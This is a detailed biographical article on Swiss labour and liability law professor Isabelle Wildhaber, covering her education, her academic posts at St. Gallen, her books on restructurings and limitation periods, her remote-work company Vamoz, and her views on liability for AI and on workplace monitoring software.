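# Isabelle Wildhaber: Swiss labour law professor at the University of St. Gallen

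## How was Isabelle Wildhaber trained, and where did she practise law?

Isabelle Wildhaber (born 1973) is a Swiss lawyer and, since August 2015, full professor of private and business law at the University of St. Gallen, with a focus on labour law. She also writes on artificial intelligence. The two subjects overlap when an employer buys software that screens applicants or measures how staff work, because labour law largely determines what the employer may do with it and what employees may learn about it. Swiss journalists often ask her about such questions. The University of St. Gallen's list of her press appearances, *Outreach*, includes pieces on ChatGPT in companies (February 2023), on whether employees need protection from their firms' algorithms (November 2023) and on the risks of AI at work (August 2024). Before this work, she received a Swiss legal education, spent some years at a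 large American law firm and wrote a long book about what happens to employees when companies change hands.

### Basel, Harvard and two bar admissions

Wildhaber finished school in Ottawa in 1991 and began studying law in Basel the same year. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists a Lizentiat in 1996, passed summa cum laude after three semesters in Geneva. The Lizentiat completed a full law course in Switzerland before universities there adopted bachelor's and master's degrees. It was closer to a master's, and graduates could go on to the bar or a doctorate. Her University of St. Gallen research profile, *Isabelle Wildhaber*, lists it as "First Law Degree", which can sound like a bachelor's.

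Wildhaber began her traineeships with nine months at Vischer, a law firm in Basel. She then spent two months at the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which at the time screened complaints before they could reach the European Court of Human Rights, followed by three months at a civil court in Bern. The court of appeal of the canton of Basel-Stadt admitted her to the bar in May 1998.

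She wrote her doctoral thesis in 1998 and 1999 under the Basel law professor Ernst A. Kramer, with twelve months of research in Göttingen and two at Yale. The thesis compared how different legal systems treat liability for genetically engineered products. She again received summa cum laude from Basel, and the thesis won the Basel law faculty's prize in 2000 and the Professor Walther Hug Prize in 2001.

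The second, the Professor Walther Hug Prize, is a prestigious national award that several people can win in the same year. Its founder, Walther Hug (1898–1980), had a Harvard doctorate and became professor of private and commercial law at St. Gallen in 1932 and later the university's rector, according to Legal Anthology's *Walther Hug*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Berkman Fellow Urs Gasser Earns Prestigious Professor Walther Hug-Preis Schweiz Award*, a Harvard notice about a later winner, describes the award as a prize for the best dissertation in the country. Wildhaber's plural, "best legal dissertations", is more accurate, since the University of Basel's *Winners of the Professor Walther Hug Prize* lists two winners from Basel alone in each of 2021, 2022 and 2023.

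After her doctorate, she returned to Vischer in 1999–2000, this time as an employed lawyer. She then studied at Harvard Law School for an LL.M., a one-year master's degree that many foreign lawyers take before working in the United States. She held a Gammon fellowship there and three other research grants, including one from the University of Basel's fund for young academics. Alongside her studies, she worked as an assistant in internet law at Harvard's Kennedy School. By her own account, she was admitted to the New York bar in August 2001.

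### New York and Frankfurt

In September 2001 Wildhaber joined Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, an international law firm based in New York. She told Frenzer in *Future of Work*, a November 2023 interview for the Swiss legal publisher Weblaw, that she had dreamed of going to Harvard and then working in New York. The firm's office was in One Liberty Plaza, next to the South Tower of the World Trade Center. She had been in the job only days when the attacks of 11 September happened, and was on her way to work from Soho that morning. Rescuers used the office building as a triage centre and a morgue until the military closed it off.

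After the September 11 attacks left Cleary Gottlieb with no usable office in New York, the firm sent Wildhaber to Frankfurt for two months. She returned to New York for another year, then moved permanently to the German practice, partly for personal reasons and partly because she no longer wanted to spend her days at Ground Zero.

Wildhaber calls her time at the firm very instructive, but she left because the hours did not suit her in the long run. She values her freedom, and the work was "too time-consuming for me". After the birth of her first child, she took up a research grant at Humboldt University in Berlin, which she found much easier to combine with a family. She told Frenzer that the step took less courage than it might have. Her father, Luzius Wildhaber, was a law professor and president of the European Court of Human Rights, and she had known academic life since childhood.

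Sources differ by a year on when Wildhaber moved from Cleary Gottlieb to the university. Her CV lists her at the firm from 2001 to 2005, with maternity and parental leave in 2004–2005, and dates the start of her Berlin research and the grant behind it to 2005. Her University of St. Gallen profile lists her at the firm until 2006 and dates the start of the research and grant to that year. The CV is probably the better guide because it is more detailed and includes her leave. But an employment contract that continued for some months after she stopped working would explain both dates, and nothing on record rules that out.

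### A habilitation from Berlin or from Zurich?

Scholars in German-speaking countries have traditionally qualified for a chair in law by completing a habilitation, a second major thesis after the doctorate. A faculty that accepts the thesis grants the venia legendi, the right to teach a named field at a university, and the scholar may then use the title Privatdozentin (PD).

Wildhaber did her research at Humboldt's institute for German and European company, business and labour law. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public funder of research, supported her from 2005 to 2009 with a grant for advanced researchers, and the Holcim Foundation, which promotes academic training, funded her in 2009–2010. Both grants were for a project called "Das Arbeitsrecht bei Umstrukturierungen", the title she later gave the book. She became an assistant professor at St. Gallen in 2010,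 and in August 2011 the University of Zurich made her a Privatdozentin, with a venia legendi in private and business law.

Short biographies tend to credit Wildhaber's habilitation to Humboldt University Berlin alone, probably because her CV and her University of St. Gallen profile both list Zurich separately. The CV places the "Habilitation" at the Humboldt institute in 2005–2010 and lists the Zurich title and venia legendi on another line. The St. Gallen profile gives "Habilitation, Humboldt University Berlin" for 2006–2010, then the venia legendi from Zurich in 2011.

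Wildhaber's own references to the book point to Zurich instead. Her list of publications (*Publikationsverzeichnis*) describes it as "zugleich Habil. Uni Zürich 2011", meaning that it is also her Zurich habilitation thesis. *Umstrukturierungen* (Wildhaber 2018), a handbook chapter on the same subject, cites it as "Habil. Zürich", a label that in German legal citation names the university that accepted the thesis. The two sets of entries are compatible because "habilitation" can mean either the years of work, which she did in Berlin, or the qualification at the end of them, which is from Zurich.

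### The book on restructurings

*Das Arbeitsrecht bei Umstrukturierungen* ("Labour Law in Restructurings") examines what happens to jobs, contracts and collective agreements (union contracts that set pay and conditions for a whole workforce) when a business is sold, merged or split. Schulthess in Zurich published the 538-page book in 2011. Wildhaber had already written about parts of the subject in one article in 2007 and seven in 2008, covering topics such as employees' stock options after a sale and how an employer can leave a collective agreement. Her 2018 chapter, which draws on the book throughout and covers the law up to June 2017, is a good introduction to it.

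Much depends on whether the employer is still the same legal person afterwards. If a company closes a workshop or cuts staff, the employer stays the same and the ordinary rules on dismissal apply. The employer also stays the same if an investor buys the company's shares (a share deal), because the employees' contracts are with the company, not its owners. The difficult cases are those where the business itself moves to another legal person through a sale of its assets (an asset deal), a merger or a split.

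Under Article 333 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, the statute that contains most Swiss contract law, employment contracts pass to the new owner when a business or part of one is transferred, unless the employee refuses. They pass with "all attendant rights and obligations", according to the English version in Lawbrary's *Art. 333*. The present wording dates from May 1994. Because Swiss lawmakers modelled the article on European rules, the Federal Supreme Court, Switzerland's highest court, interprets it in line with European law.

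Suppose a machine maker sells its packaging plant to a competitor on 1 July, along with the equipment, the customers and most of the staff. A fitter has worked in the plant for six years. A collective agreement covers her job, and her employer still owes her overtime pay that fell due in May.

Before anything else one has to ask whether this is a transfer at all. Wildhaber sets out four conditions:

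- The thing sold must be a business or a distinct part of one.
- The employer must hand it over to a third party.
- The business must keep its identity.
- The employee's job must belong to it.

The third condition causes the most trouble. Courts weigh seven factors from European case law, including the kind of business, whether equipment, staff and customers move across, how similar the work is before and after, and how long any interruption lasts. Wildhaber says the buyer must settle into a nest that somebody else has made and may not build a new one. The packaging plant easily meets this condition. If the machine maker had only given its packaging work to an outside contractor, who took over no staff or equipment, there would be no transfer, because a task on its own is not a business. The fourth condition can exclude some employees. The fitter works in the plant, but a payroll clerk at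 head office who handles the plant's wages works for the plant without being part of it, and so stays behind.

On 1 July, the fitter's contract passes to the competitor unchanged, so her pay stays the same and her six years of service still count. She has no claim to a higher rate, even if the competitor pays its own fitters more. Separate contracts with the old employer, such as a loan or the lease of a company flat, do not transfer automatically. The competitor must observe the collective agreement for one year, unless the agreement expires or is terminated sooner.

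The fitter may refuse the transfer in any form and without giving a reason, but refusing ends her job and doesn't let her stay with the old employer. If the old employer receives her refusal on 10 June, her job ends on 31 August, because the statutory notice period for someone in her seventh year is two months to the end of a month. This period applies even if her contract sets a longer one. Since the job still exists on 1 July, it passes to the competitor, and she works there for July and August.

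She can claim the overtime from either company. The old employer also remains liable, alongside the new one, for what falls due between the sale and the date on which the contract could ordinarily have ended. Wildhaber explains that the rule exists because the law has given the employee a new contracting party whose finances she does not know. The rule does not cover unpaid social insurance contributions.

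This protection secures the contract at the moment of the handover but does little for it later. The competitor may afterwards give notice and offer the fitter a new contract on worse terms, provided it keeps to the notice periods. If the competitor had bought the machine maker's shares instead of the plant, Article 333 would not have applied. The fitter would have kept her contract with the same company, but with no right of refusal and no second debtor, and there would have been no duty to inform and consult the workforce about a transfer. Wildhaber treats the choice between the two kinds of deal as decisive for employment law, and she writes with the deal-makers in mind. Her chapter includes practical tips on what counts against a transfer, such as a long interruption, a decision not to take on staff or a change in how the business works.

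The Swiss Merger Act adjusts the rules for mergers and splits. After a merger the old company no longer exists, so it cannot share liability with the new one. Employees instead have a right to security for their claims from the company that absorbed it. In a split the old employer usually survives. Joint liability under Article 333 then applies, and employees can also demand security.

Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who refuses a transfer must notify the old employer or the new one, and Wildhaber would accept either. She also criticises SR Technics, a leading judgment in which the Federal Supreme Court held that the parties cannot contract out of the automatic transfer. She thinks an employee should be able to waive it, or agree to end the contract, once a particular transfer is imminent.

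## What does her chair at St. Gallen cover, and what roles and publications came with it?

Wildhaber moved to St. Gallen in 2010, a year before the restructurings book appeared. Her first post there was a half-time assistant professorship in employment and liability law, the subjects of her habilitation and doctorate respectively. According to her CV, she also helped lead a university research area on companies, innovation and risk, and represented academic staff below professorial rank in the Law School's assembly.

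She became a full professor on 1 August 2015, initially at 75 per cent of full time and later at 100 per cent. Her chair covers more than employment law. Its title begins with private law, which governs dealings between people and between firms, including contracts and claims for damages. The University of St. Gallen's profile of her lists an introduction to private law for first-year students, a course on liability, master's courses in labour law and an occasional course on thesis writing. She previously taught courses on disaster law and biotechnology. The university's December 2025 job advertisement, *Doktorand/in / Assistenz (m/w/d)*, lists the chair's research fields as the law of obligations, labour law, liability, life-sciences law, risk and innovation, and automation and robotics.

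The University of Zurich, where she had been a Privatdozentin since 2011, made her a titular professor in 2018. Swiss universities give this title to established lecturers who don't hold a chair at the university. It is more an honour than a job, and her CV lists it under awards.

### Which offices does she still hold?

Wildhaber has been a director of the Institute for Work and Employment Research (FAA-HSG) since December 2015. According to the institute's annual report, *FAA HSG Jahresbericht 2025* (2025), the managing director is Antoinette Weibel, a professor of personnel management, and the other two directors are Wildhaber and Blagoy Blagoev, a professor of organisation studies. Wildhaber's CV, which stops in 2024, still lists her as managing director.

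She has been vice-dean of the Law School since 2023. The annual report for 2025 still lists her as deputy dean and also names her as a member of the university's new senate committee. No later source confirms either office.

The undated *Team* page on FAA-HSG's website also lists her chair and names ten people working for her, three of them doctoral candidates. It gives Weibel and Blagoev the title of director but lists Wildhaber only as a professor. The difference may just reflect how someone filled in the entries, but it leaves her directorship, too, certain only for 2025.

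### Lawyers and management scholars in one institute

The FAA-HSG dates from 1987 and studies work and employer-employee relations from both a legal and an economic perspective. Before Blagoev arrived, it described itself as having two departments, labour law under Wildhaber and personnel management under Weibel. Its past subjects include flexible working hours, pay discrimination, the value of unpaid work, and how moving production abroad affects Swiss jobs.

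Part of its money comes from the university, and the rest comes from a society whose members include companies, employers' associations, workers' organisations and individuals. A three-member advisory board has replaced the executive committee. One member is a professor of management, one sits on the board of a German bank, and one helps to run the working-conditions section at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, the federal office responsible for labour policy.

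In January 2026 the institute took a new German name, which translates as Institute for Work, Work Organisation and Transformation. A new university law required the name to start with "Institut". The institute kept its old abbreviation.

The lawyers and the management scholars run separate chairs, and their joint publications have mostly been about what employers do with data on their staff. The subject needs both disciplines, because a lawyer can say whether a company may record how long each employee spends on a call, but not whether people will still trust the company once it does. Weibel has worked on trust and control since her doctorate in 2002. With five co-authors, she and Wildhaber wrote a conference paper on workplace surveillance, which won an award for the best paper proposal at an Academy of Management conference in 2018, and a 2019 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*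 on personnel decisions made with algorithms. Both came out during a project on big data and employee trust that Wildhaber led from 2017 to 2021 within NRP 75, the national research programme on big data.

It is less clear how much the directors work together now. The 2025 annual report lists no publication that Wildhaber wrote with either of the other directors. Her co-authors that year were mostly doctoral students and assistants from the institute.

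### Equality and appointments

Wildhaber was president of the university's equality commission from 2015 to 2024 and the rector's delegate for equality, diversity and inclusion from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2019 she also chaired the committee that heard complaints about bullying and sexual harassment. The university then dissolved that committee because it had adopted a new conciliation procedure.

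In her 2023 interview with Frenzer, she said that St. Gallen had made many changes to how it appoints professors and had also introduced unconscious bias training for members of appointment committees. She said these measures had contributed to the appointment of many more women over the previous five years.

She is well placed to know, having sat on ten appointment committees at St. Gallen since 2015, one in Zurich and two in Lausanne. But she was also judging her own work, and she gave no figures. More women may have applied in those years, or more chairs may have fallen vacant, and she did not separate such causes from the effect of the training. She said the number of women in tenure-track professorships at Swiss universities was still very low. She thinks this perpetuates itself, because female students are more likely to consider a career when they see a woman lecturing.

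Her legal writing also covers the subject. In 2023 she and Frédéric Barth, a doctoral candidate at her chair, published an article on "diversity monitoring". An employer that wants to know whether it discriminates by origin or religion needs data on these characteristics of its staff, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

### Textbooks and commentaries

Much of Wildhaber's published work consists of reference works, such as commentaries and textbooks. Swiss private law is mostly in codes, so lawyers start with the relevant article, but it is often short and doesn't settle the question. A commentary goes through the code article by article and explains what the courts have decided, where scholars disagree and what the commentator thinks. Judges and practising lawyers use commentaries constantly, and Swiss courts cite them. A textbook explains a whole field and is a better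 starting point for students and lawyers from other fields.

Wildhaber's list of publications has three textbooks that went through several editions:

- *Schweizerisches Arbeitsrecht* ("Swiss Labour Law") reached its fifth edition in 2024, at 412 pages. She wrote the fourth with Wolfgang Portmann, and Roger Rudolph joined them for the fifth.
- *Ausservertragliches Haftpflichtrecht*, which reached its sixth edition in 2024, deals with extra-contractual liability, the duty to pay for harm done to someone with whom one has no relevant contract. A driver who hits a cyclist is the usual sort of case. Heinz Rey began the book, and Wildhaber was his co-author for the fifth edition (2018) and the sixth.
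- An introduction to contract law, written with Vito Roberto and Bernhard Stehle for students of business law, came out in a new edition every year from 2017 to 2021.

The largest of the commentaries is her volume in the *Berner Kommentar*, a long-established series on Swiss private law. She wrote it with Sevda Dede, and it appeared in 2021. Its 636 pages cover sixteen articles of the Code of Obligations on limitation periods, which determine how long a creditor can wait before the debtor may refuse to pay. A grant from the University of St. Gallen's basic research fund supported the work from 2018 to 2020.

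The fitter from the packaging plant shows why this detail is useful. Her overtime pay fell due in May, and Article 128 gives her five years to claim it. If she sues in the sixth year, the court will reject her claim as too late only if her former employer raises the deadline. During negotiations, the employer can promise not to raise it, so she doesn't have to sue just to keep the claim from expiring. Such a promise raises further questions, including when the employer may make it and how long it lasts. Wildhaber and Dede wrote a separate chapter on these waivers in 2019.

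They later published notes on two Federal Supreme Court rulings. In one, the court interpreted the five-year rule narrowly, so fewer claims fall under it. In 2022 they asked whether Article 129, which forbids the parties to change the statutory periods by agreement, is still defensible.

The *Kurzkommentar zum Obligationenrecht*, a short commentary on the Code of Obligations, is meant for quicker reference. Wildhaber edited its second edition (2025) with Daniel Häusermann and Heinrich Honsell. It covers the whole code in well over 1,300 pages. She and three co-authors wrote about 75 of those pages, on notice, dismissal, the end of the employment contract and non-compete clauses. The part on non-compete clauses and the two articles after them runs to about two pages per article.

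Practising lawyers both use the short commentary and write for it. *Employment and Labour Law* (2010), a page from the large Swiss law firm Lenz & Staehelin, lists the commentary on Articles 735 to 735d, which deal with shareholders' votes on executive pay.

### Work for unions and employers

In 2014 Wildhaber wrote a legal opinion for the Swiss Federation of Trade Unions on what minimum wages Swiss law allows and where it sets limits. She published it in a labour law journal the same year. In May 2014 Swiss voters had rejected the federation's proposal for a national minimum wage. Readers should know who commissioned a legal opinion, because the client chooses the question and pays for the answer, and the published title names the federation.

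She has since kept up her contacts on both sides. In 2025 she chaired a panel on collective labour law at the same federation's conference in Bern and gave a webinar on "working from anywhere" for the Swiss banks' employers' association.

Working from home, and later from abroad, had by then become one of her regular subjects. In 2020 she published an article on labour law in the pandemic, and in 2021 she edited *Handbuch Homeoffice*, a handbook on the law of working from home. She and Thomas Pietruszak wrote its chapter on health protection and working hours, which are difficult matters at home because an employer remains responsible for conditions in a room it does not control. In 2025 she and Christina Winter published a chapter on cross-border commuters, who live in one country, work for an employer in another and may now work from home for part of the week.

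### Vamoz

In 2022 Wildhaber co-founded Vamoz AG, which sells employers access to online software for remote work abroad, and became its chief legal officer. Her CV lists both roles as current in 2024.

An employee in Zurich might want to work from her parents' house in Italy for two weeks. She enters the request in the software, and the personnel department decides using the information it supplies. If the department approves, automated steps guide her and the department through the paperwork for travel insurance, a visa if she needs one, and the A1 certificate, which proves that she remains in the Swiss social insurance system. If the department refuses, the software gives her the reasons, so the department doesn't have to tell her itself. Her supervisor can see where and when team members are working.

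Wildhaber told Frenzer that trips like this are neither business travel nor holiday and fall into a legal grey area because existing laws do not fully cover them. Her view as a law professor is also the reason a company might buy Vamoz, which she co-founded. In the same interview, she said that Vamoz raises productivity and well-being while leaving employers in control "in a non-invasive way", but she offered no data for this.

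Wildhaber therefore has a commercial interest in a field she also comments on as a scholar. She openly lists the company, Vamoz, at the top of her CV beside her university posts. Her 2025 webinar for bank employers covered legal compliance and practical implementation when staff work from anywhere, and Vamoz sells employers help with both. Her interest in the company is relevant when she describes the law on remote work abroad as unclear or risky. It matters much less for her views on limitation periods or dismissal, which are outside the company's business.

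## How did a labour lawyer come to write on robots and AI?

Wildhaber came to robots and AI mainly through liability law, which she took up before labour law. In the 1990s lawyers were asking who should pay if gene technology caused harm that nobody foresaw, and they now ask the same question about AI.

### Engineered maize and earthquakes

Her prize-winning Basel dissertation, *Produkthaftung im Gentechnikrecht* (2000), is a 399-page study of product liability, a producer's liability for the harm its defective products cause. According to the German National Library's keywords, it covers Switzerland, Germany and the United States. The SNSF gave her a grant for work on liability and biotechnology in 1998–99, and a Novartis foundation gave her another in 1999–2000, when Novartis sold genetically engineered maize as well as drugs.

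Liability law generally requires an injured person to prove that somebody was careless. Switzerland's Product Liability Act of 1993 dropped that requirement for claims against producers, so the injured person need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the producer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale. This exception hardly matters for a ladder with a loose rung, but it could protect the producer of an engineered maize that turns out, years later, to cause an allergy for which no test existed.

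Wildhaber stayed with gene technology for more than a decade. In 2009 she published a second book, on how four German statutes combine when a genetically engineered product does harm, and became the liability expert for a national research project on growing engineered and conventional crops side by side. Pollen from engineered maize can drift into a neighbour's organic field, and the neighbour may then have to sell the crop for less, even though nobody has been hurt. Under the Swiss Gene Technology Act, certain claims of this kind must be made against the permit holder. In a 2011 article, Wildhaber pointed out that the neighbour often cannot tell who that is. She cites that page of the article in her 2025 chapter on AI, where she argues that injured people need somebody visible to turn to.

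Her year at Harvard's Kennedy School seems to have had less influence. In 2000–2001 she was a research assistant to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Austrian lawyer who later co-wrote the bestseller *Big Data*. But her publication list has nothing on internet law until 2015, when she wrote about employees who lose their jobs over social media.

Wildhaber next turned to disasters. In November 2012 she gave her inaugural lecture at Zurich on who is liable for catastrophes, from floods to accidents in nuclear power stations (Wildhaber, in *Vortragsverzeichnis*). From 2012 to 2014 she advised the Federal Office for Civil Protection on liability for natural disasters, especially earthquakes. Her legal opinion for the office, dated December 2014, deals with the experts who inspect buildings after an earthquake. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the inspector, the state or nobody is liable if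 an inspector lets a family go home and an aftershock then brings the house down.

In 2015 she wrote about the same problem using the case of L'Aquila, the Italian city where an earthquake killed about 300 people in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring residents beforehand, and an appeal court later cleared the scientists. In May 2014 she and Anne van Aaken organised a conference on critical infrastructure, systems such as power grids whose failure would disrupt a whole country. They published a joint article on state liability in this field the following year.

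These cases resemble AI accidents in that several people and organisations contribute to the harm and the person harmed knows least about what went wrong.

### Robots as bosses and colleagues

In June 2015 Wildhaber and her St. Gallen colleague Thomas Burri held a conference called "Man and Machine: When Systems Take Decisions Autonomously". The research area she helped to lead ran this conference and the one on infrastructure, and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* devoted an issue to each. So she was already studying autonomous machines as a question of risk before she took up her chair that August.

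Wildhaber came to the labour-law side of the topic through her chair at St. Gallen. Her inaugural lecture there in April 2016, "Die Roboter kommen" ("The Robots Are Coming"), covered the consequences of robots for work and labour law, and she published it as a 37-page article that year. In October 2016 she and Melinda Lohmann, who writes on liability for robots, organised a conference on robot law. They edited its papers for a special issue of the Swiss law journal *AJP*, published in February 2017.

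Wildhaber's own article there, *Robotik am Arbeitsplatz* (2017), deals with robots that are used in personnel management, give employees instructions, or work beside them and may injure them. She wrote that lawyers had hardly begun to discuss these matters. In 2018 she wrote about the subject for an international readership in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, the Workplace, Employment Law*, the only one of the 25 chapters in the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence* whose title mentions the workplace.

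She gives a short English account of her views in HR Magazine's *The robots are coming*. The article is undated but must be from December 2015 or later, because it names her as director of the FAA-HSG.

One of her examples is a robot from the Japanese company Hitachi that assigns tasks to employees. She accepts such a robot as long as its instructions stay within what a human boss could order and a senior manager takes responsibility for them. A machine may also work out and propose who should be dismissed, but under most national employment laws only a human can give notice.

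How much this protects employees depends on what the human does with the proposal. In a 2023 interview with Bosse, *Wer haftet für KI?*, Wildhaber said that, according to her team's studies of AI at work, users would rarely override such systems. A manager who signs whatever the software proposes complies with the rule but gives the employee little protection.

Robots also make it harder to apply the rules on safety at work. A traditional industrial robot does one job behind safety bars, and staff know to keep out. Collaborative robots, or cobots, work outside the bars and next to people. Care robots are even harder to make rules for, because they do many different tasks in places that are not precisely defined, among people with no special training. Wildhaber thought safety standards for them had to be international, and cited one for care robots that the standards body ISO issued in 2014.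 ISO also has a specification for cobots, with rules for analysing and controlling the risks. She added that humans and robots would both need training.

Her least familiar example is the exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears to lift heavy loads or to walk despite a spinal injury. She asked whether the law should treat it as part of the body. If it does, a colleague who breaks one may have injured a person, not just damaged equipment. She also thought some employees might be entitled to one from their employer as a "reasonable accommodation", an adjustment that lets a disabled person do the job.

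Despite these open questions, she did not ask for a robot statute. She wanted lawmakers to "exercise restraint until the necessity for new laws becomes clear", and to consider robots together with other changes such as migration and globalisation. One reason to think she was right is that the subject changed quickly. She had planned a lecture on the liability risks of robotics for a 2020 conference in Lucerne. The pandemic delayed it, and when she spoke in November 2021, her title was the liability risks of artificial intelligence. A robot statute from 2016 might well not have covered software that has no body. But while lawmakers wait, people injured by machines have to rely on the old rules.

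### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Her later work deals with those people. She published a 55-page introduction to liability for AI in 2021. In 2024 she published an article on solutions for Switzerland and a chapter on operators, meaning whoever runs a technology, such as its user, owner or keeper, rather than its maker. She published *Extrawurst Schweiz*, a chapter on product liability, in 2025.

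Wildhaber thinks AI makes an injured person's case hard to prove. A self-learning system is a "black box" because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. The system may also change its behaviour as it learns, and it often depends on devices and software from several firms. The injured person must still find out whom to sue, then show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

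Researchers have been trying for years to make such systems explain their decisions. Wildhaber told Bosse that these explanations could help claimants but are sometimes very difficult and expensive to produce. She added that it is far from obvious that they would solve claimants' problems in court.

Suppose a firm in Basel runs a self-learning cleaning robot in its lobby. The robot swerves into a visitor, a freelance pianist, who breaks her wrist and loses two months of concerts. She has no contract with the firm, so her claim is extra-contractual.

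If she sues the firm under the general rule, she has to prove that it was careless, for example that it skipped a service, ignored a warning or let the robot run while the lobby was full. She doesn't know whether it did any of these things, and the firm has little reason to tell her. If she finds out that it skipped a service, she must still prove that the robot would not have swerved if the firm had serviced it. The robot's records may show what its sensors picked up and that it turned left, but not why it turned.

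Wildhaber would make this easier by having courts presume that the firm was careless and that its carelessness caused the accident. The firm could rebut either presumption, for example by producing its service records or showing that the pianist had tripped before the robot reached her. Wildhaber told Bosse that she expected agreement on a solution of this kind, though the exact wording was still open.

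Under strict liability, the firm would pay even if it had done everything right. The pianist would still have to show that the robot injured her, but not that the firm was at fault.

She could also sue the manufacturer. Under the Product Liability Act, she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she does have to prove a defect, and an unexplained swerve is not obviously one. The manufacturer may reply that the robot was sound when it left the factory and that the firm used it wrongly. Wildhaber says it will often be unclear whether a faulty product or a user's mistake caused the damage.

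### Should the operator pay at all?

The main objection to operator liability is that the operator has little control. The manufacturer programs the system, trains it and writes the instructions, and Wildhaber agrees that liability should follow control. She concludes that, on the whole, it is better to hold the manufacturer liable than the operator, and she told Bosse that the manufacturer would be the central figure in future cases.

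She replies that both kinds of liability are necessary. The operator decides when, where and for what purpose to use the system, and benefits from it. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, the manufacturer may have less control over it and the operator more. The operator is also the one the injured person can see. A patient will turn to the hospital and an employee to the employer. She wants employees to keep turning to their employers because they have special courts and procedures for such disputes. She adds that people who may be liable for an AI system will think harder about what they are using.

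This reply works well if the firm in Basel chose to run the robot at the busiest time of day. It is weaker if the manufacturer sends the robot new software every month and the firm cannot see or refuse the changes. The manufacturer then keeps much of its control after the sale, and the main reason to make the firm pay is the pianist's convenience.

Wildhaber is more sceptical about strict liability for operators. Summarising her 2024 chapter in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Gebauer and Huber (2024) report that she compares strict liability with liability for fault and clearly prefers rules for individual sectors to a general rule for all AI. Several important sectors already have strict liability, which also covers AI. In Switzerland, for example, the keeper of a car is liable for an accident even if they were not careless, whether a person or a computer was driving.

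She told Bosse she had doubts about a general rule because lawmakers would have to define AI and decide which uses are high-risk, and both are very difficult. The same product may be safe with trained staff and dangerous with the public. She also said that AI is not dangerous in general. Companies use it to plan stock or arrange appointments, and often to avoid the mistakes that tired or distracted people make.

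Her other reason is that Switzerland, she argues, regulated gene technology so heavily that hardly anyone used it, which has made lawmakers more cautious with AI. The comparison is a fair warning about regulation in general, but it is weaker evidence about liability. Swiss voters approved a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it. Liability rules can't deter farmers from planting crops they are already banned from planting.

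But she doesn't think safety rules can replace liability. Without liability, a company has too little reason to take the best possible care. Liability alone is not enough either, because accidents may be rare and a company that expects to leave the market soon may not worry about paying for them.

A successful claim is also worth little if the company is bankrupt, so the 2024 chapter ends with a discussion of insurance and compensation funds. Helmut Heiss discusses the same problem in the volume that contains Wildhaber's 2025 chapter. The EU's new product liability directive doesn't require producers to carry insurance, but it lets member states set up funds for victims who cannot collect their compensation. Heiss thinks compulsory insurance is probably justified only for certain products that could do great damage.

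### Switzerland and the new EU rules

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission did not propose this. In September 2022 it proposed one directive on defective products and another on liability for AI, which contained rules on access to evidence and presumptions much like those Wildhaber favours. In her interview with Bosse a few months later, she welcomed both the presumptions and the decision to put off strict liability. The Commission has since withdrawn the AI liability proposal, so the agreement she expected has not happened.

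The product liability directive did become law and has been in force since 9 December 2024. It treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some circumstances they can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. An operator who substantially modifies an AI system may count as its manufacturer. The rules apply to products that come on the market after 9 December 2026. The EU's AI Act sets safety requirements for AI systems. It contains no liability rules, but Wildhaber expects it to affect national liability law indirectly.

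Switzerland is not in the EU and can set its own rules. An *Extrawurst*, literally an extra sausage, is special treatment that somebody insists on, and her title asks whether Switzerland wants it in product liability too. In 2019 a federal expert group found that existing liability law was adequate for AI. In February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided against adopting the EU's AI Act. It chose to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and to change as little law as possible, mostly sector by sector. It planned to finish a bill by the end of 2026.

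Many Swiss lawyers are comfortable with this pace. A 2024 editorial in Jusletter IT, in the same issue as Wildhaber's article on solutions for Switzerland, argued that a slow start need not be a disadvantage because the country can learn from experience abroad. However, the Federal Department of Justice and Police (EJPD) found in its legal analysis that existing Swiss law, though it applies fully to AI, would need to be adjusted to meet the challenges AI poses.

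The Federal Council's decision did not mention the Product Liability Act of 1993. Wildhaber still opposes a general regime for AI, but she agrees with the government's background reports that the Act needs updating. She expects it to play a central role, alongside the rules for individual sectors, since there is no longer an EU directive on AI liability for Switzerland to copy.

Under the 1993 Act, the pianist in Basel has to prove the defect without the new presumptions. If the same robot, bought new in 2027, had hit her a few kilometres away in Germany, the directive would entitle her to ask the court for the manufacturer's evidence and, if the case proved too complex, for a presumption in her favour.

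## What has she argued about software that monitors and manages employees?

Most of what Wildhaber has written about software that ranks, times or schedules employees comes from one research project, "Big Data or Big Brother?", and a 2023 legal opinion that uses the project's data.

### What were Swiss companies measuring?

The project was part of the big-data programme NRP 75. Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, reported at the launch that the programme had CHF 25 million in total. About CHF 5 million of this was for research on big data and society, according to *NRP 75 Big Data*, a page from SERI, the federal secretariat for research, and several projects shared that sum. NRP 75's *All projects* lists Antoinette Weibel as head of this project, so Wildhaber, the law professor in its team of seven, can at most have led it jointly.

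The team wanted to know whether analysing employees' data damages their trust in the employer. Until then, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Completed research projects*, nobody had reliable data on how Swiss companies used such methods. The university's *Big Data or Big Brother* describes a plan to interview experts, survey 1,200 companies and study a few leading ones closely. A final survey would then vary the details of an invented workplace to see which ones changed people's trust.

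The team received answers from 158 large companies in its first survey, in 2018, and repeated the survey in 2020. In *Beteiligung der Arbeitnehmenden beim Einsatz von ADM-Systemen am Arbeitsplatz*, Wildhaber and Ebert (2023) report that 64.6 per cent of the companies in the first round used some form of people analytics, the collection and analysis of employee data to guide personnel decisions. In 2020 the most common tools were for keeping and developing staff (63 per cent), and many of these were simple online surveys. Tools for managing performance came next (47 per cent), including software that logs keystrokes and internet use. Recruitment tools were less common (39 per cent) but had grown fastest.

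Only 9 per cent of the companies consulted their workforce before deciding to buy such a system, while 90 per cent involved the personnel department and 64 per cent the IT department. About one in ten asked a union for its views on the design or use of the tools, and six in ten brought in consultants.

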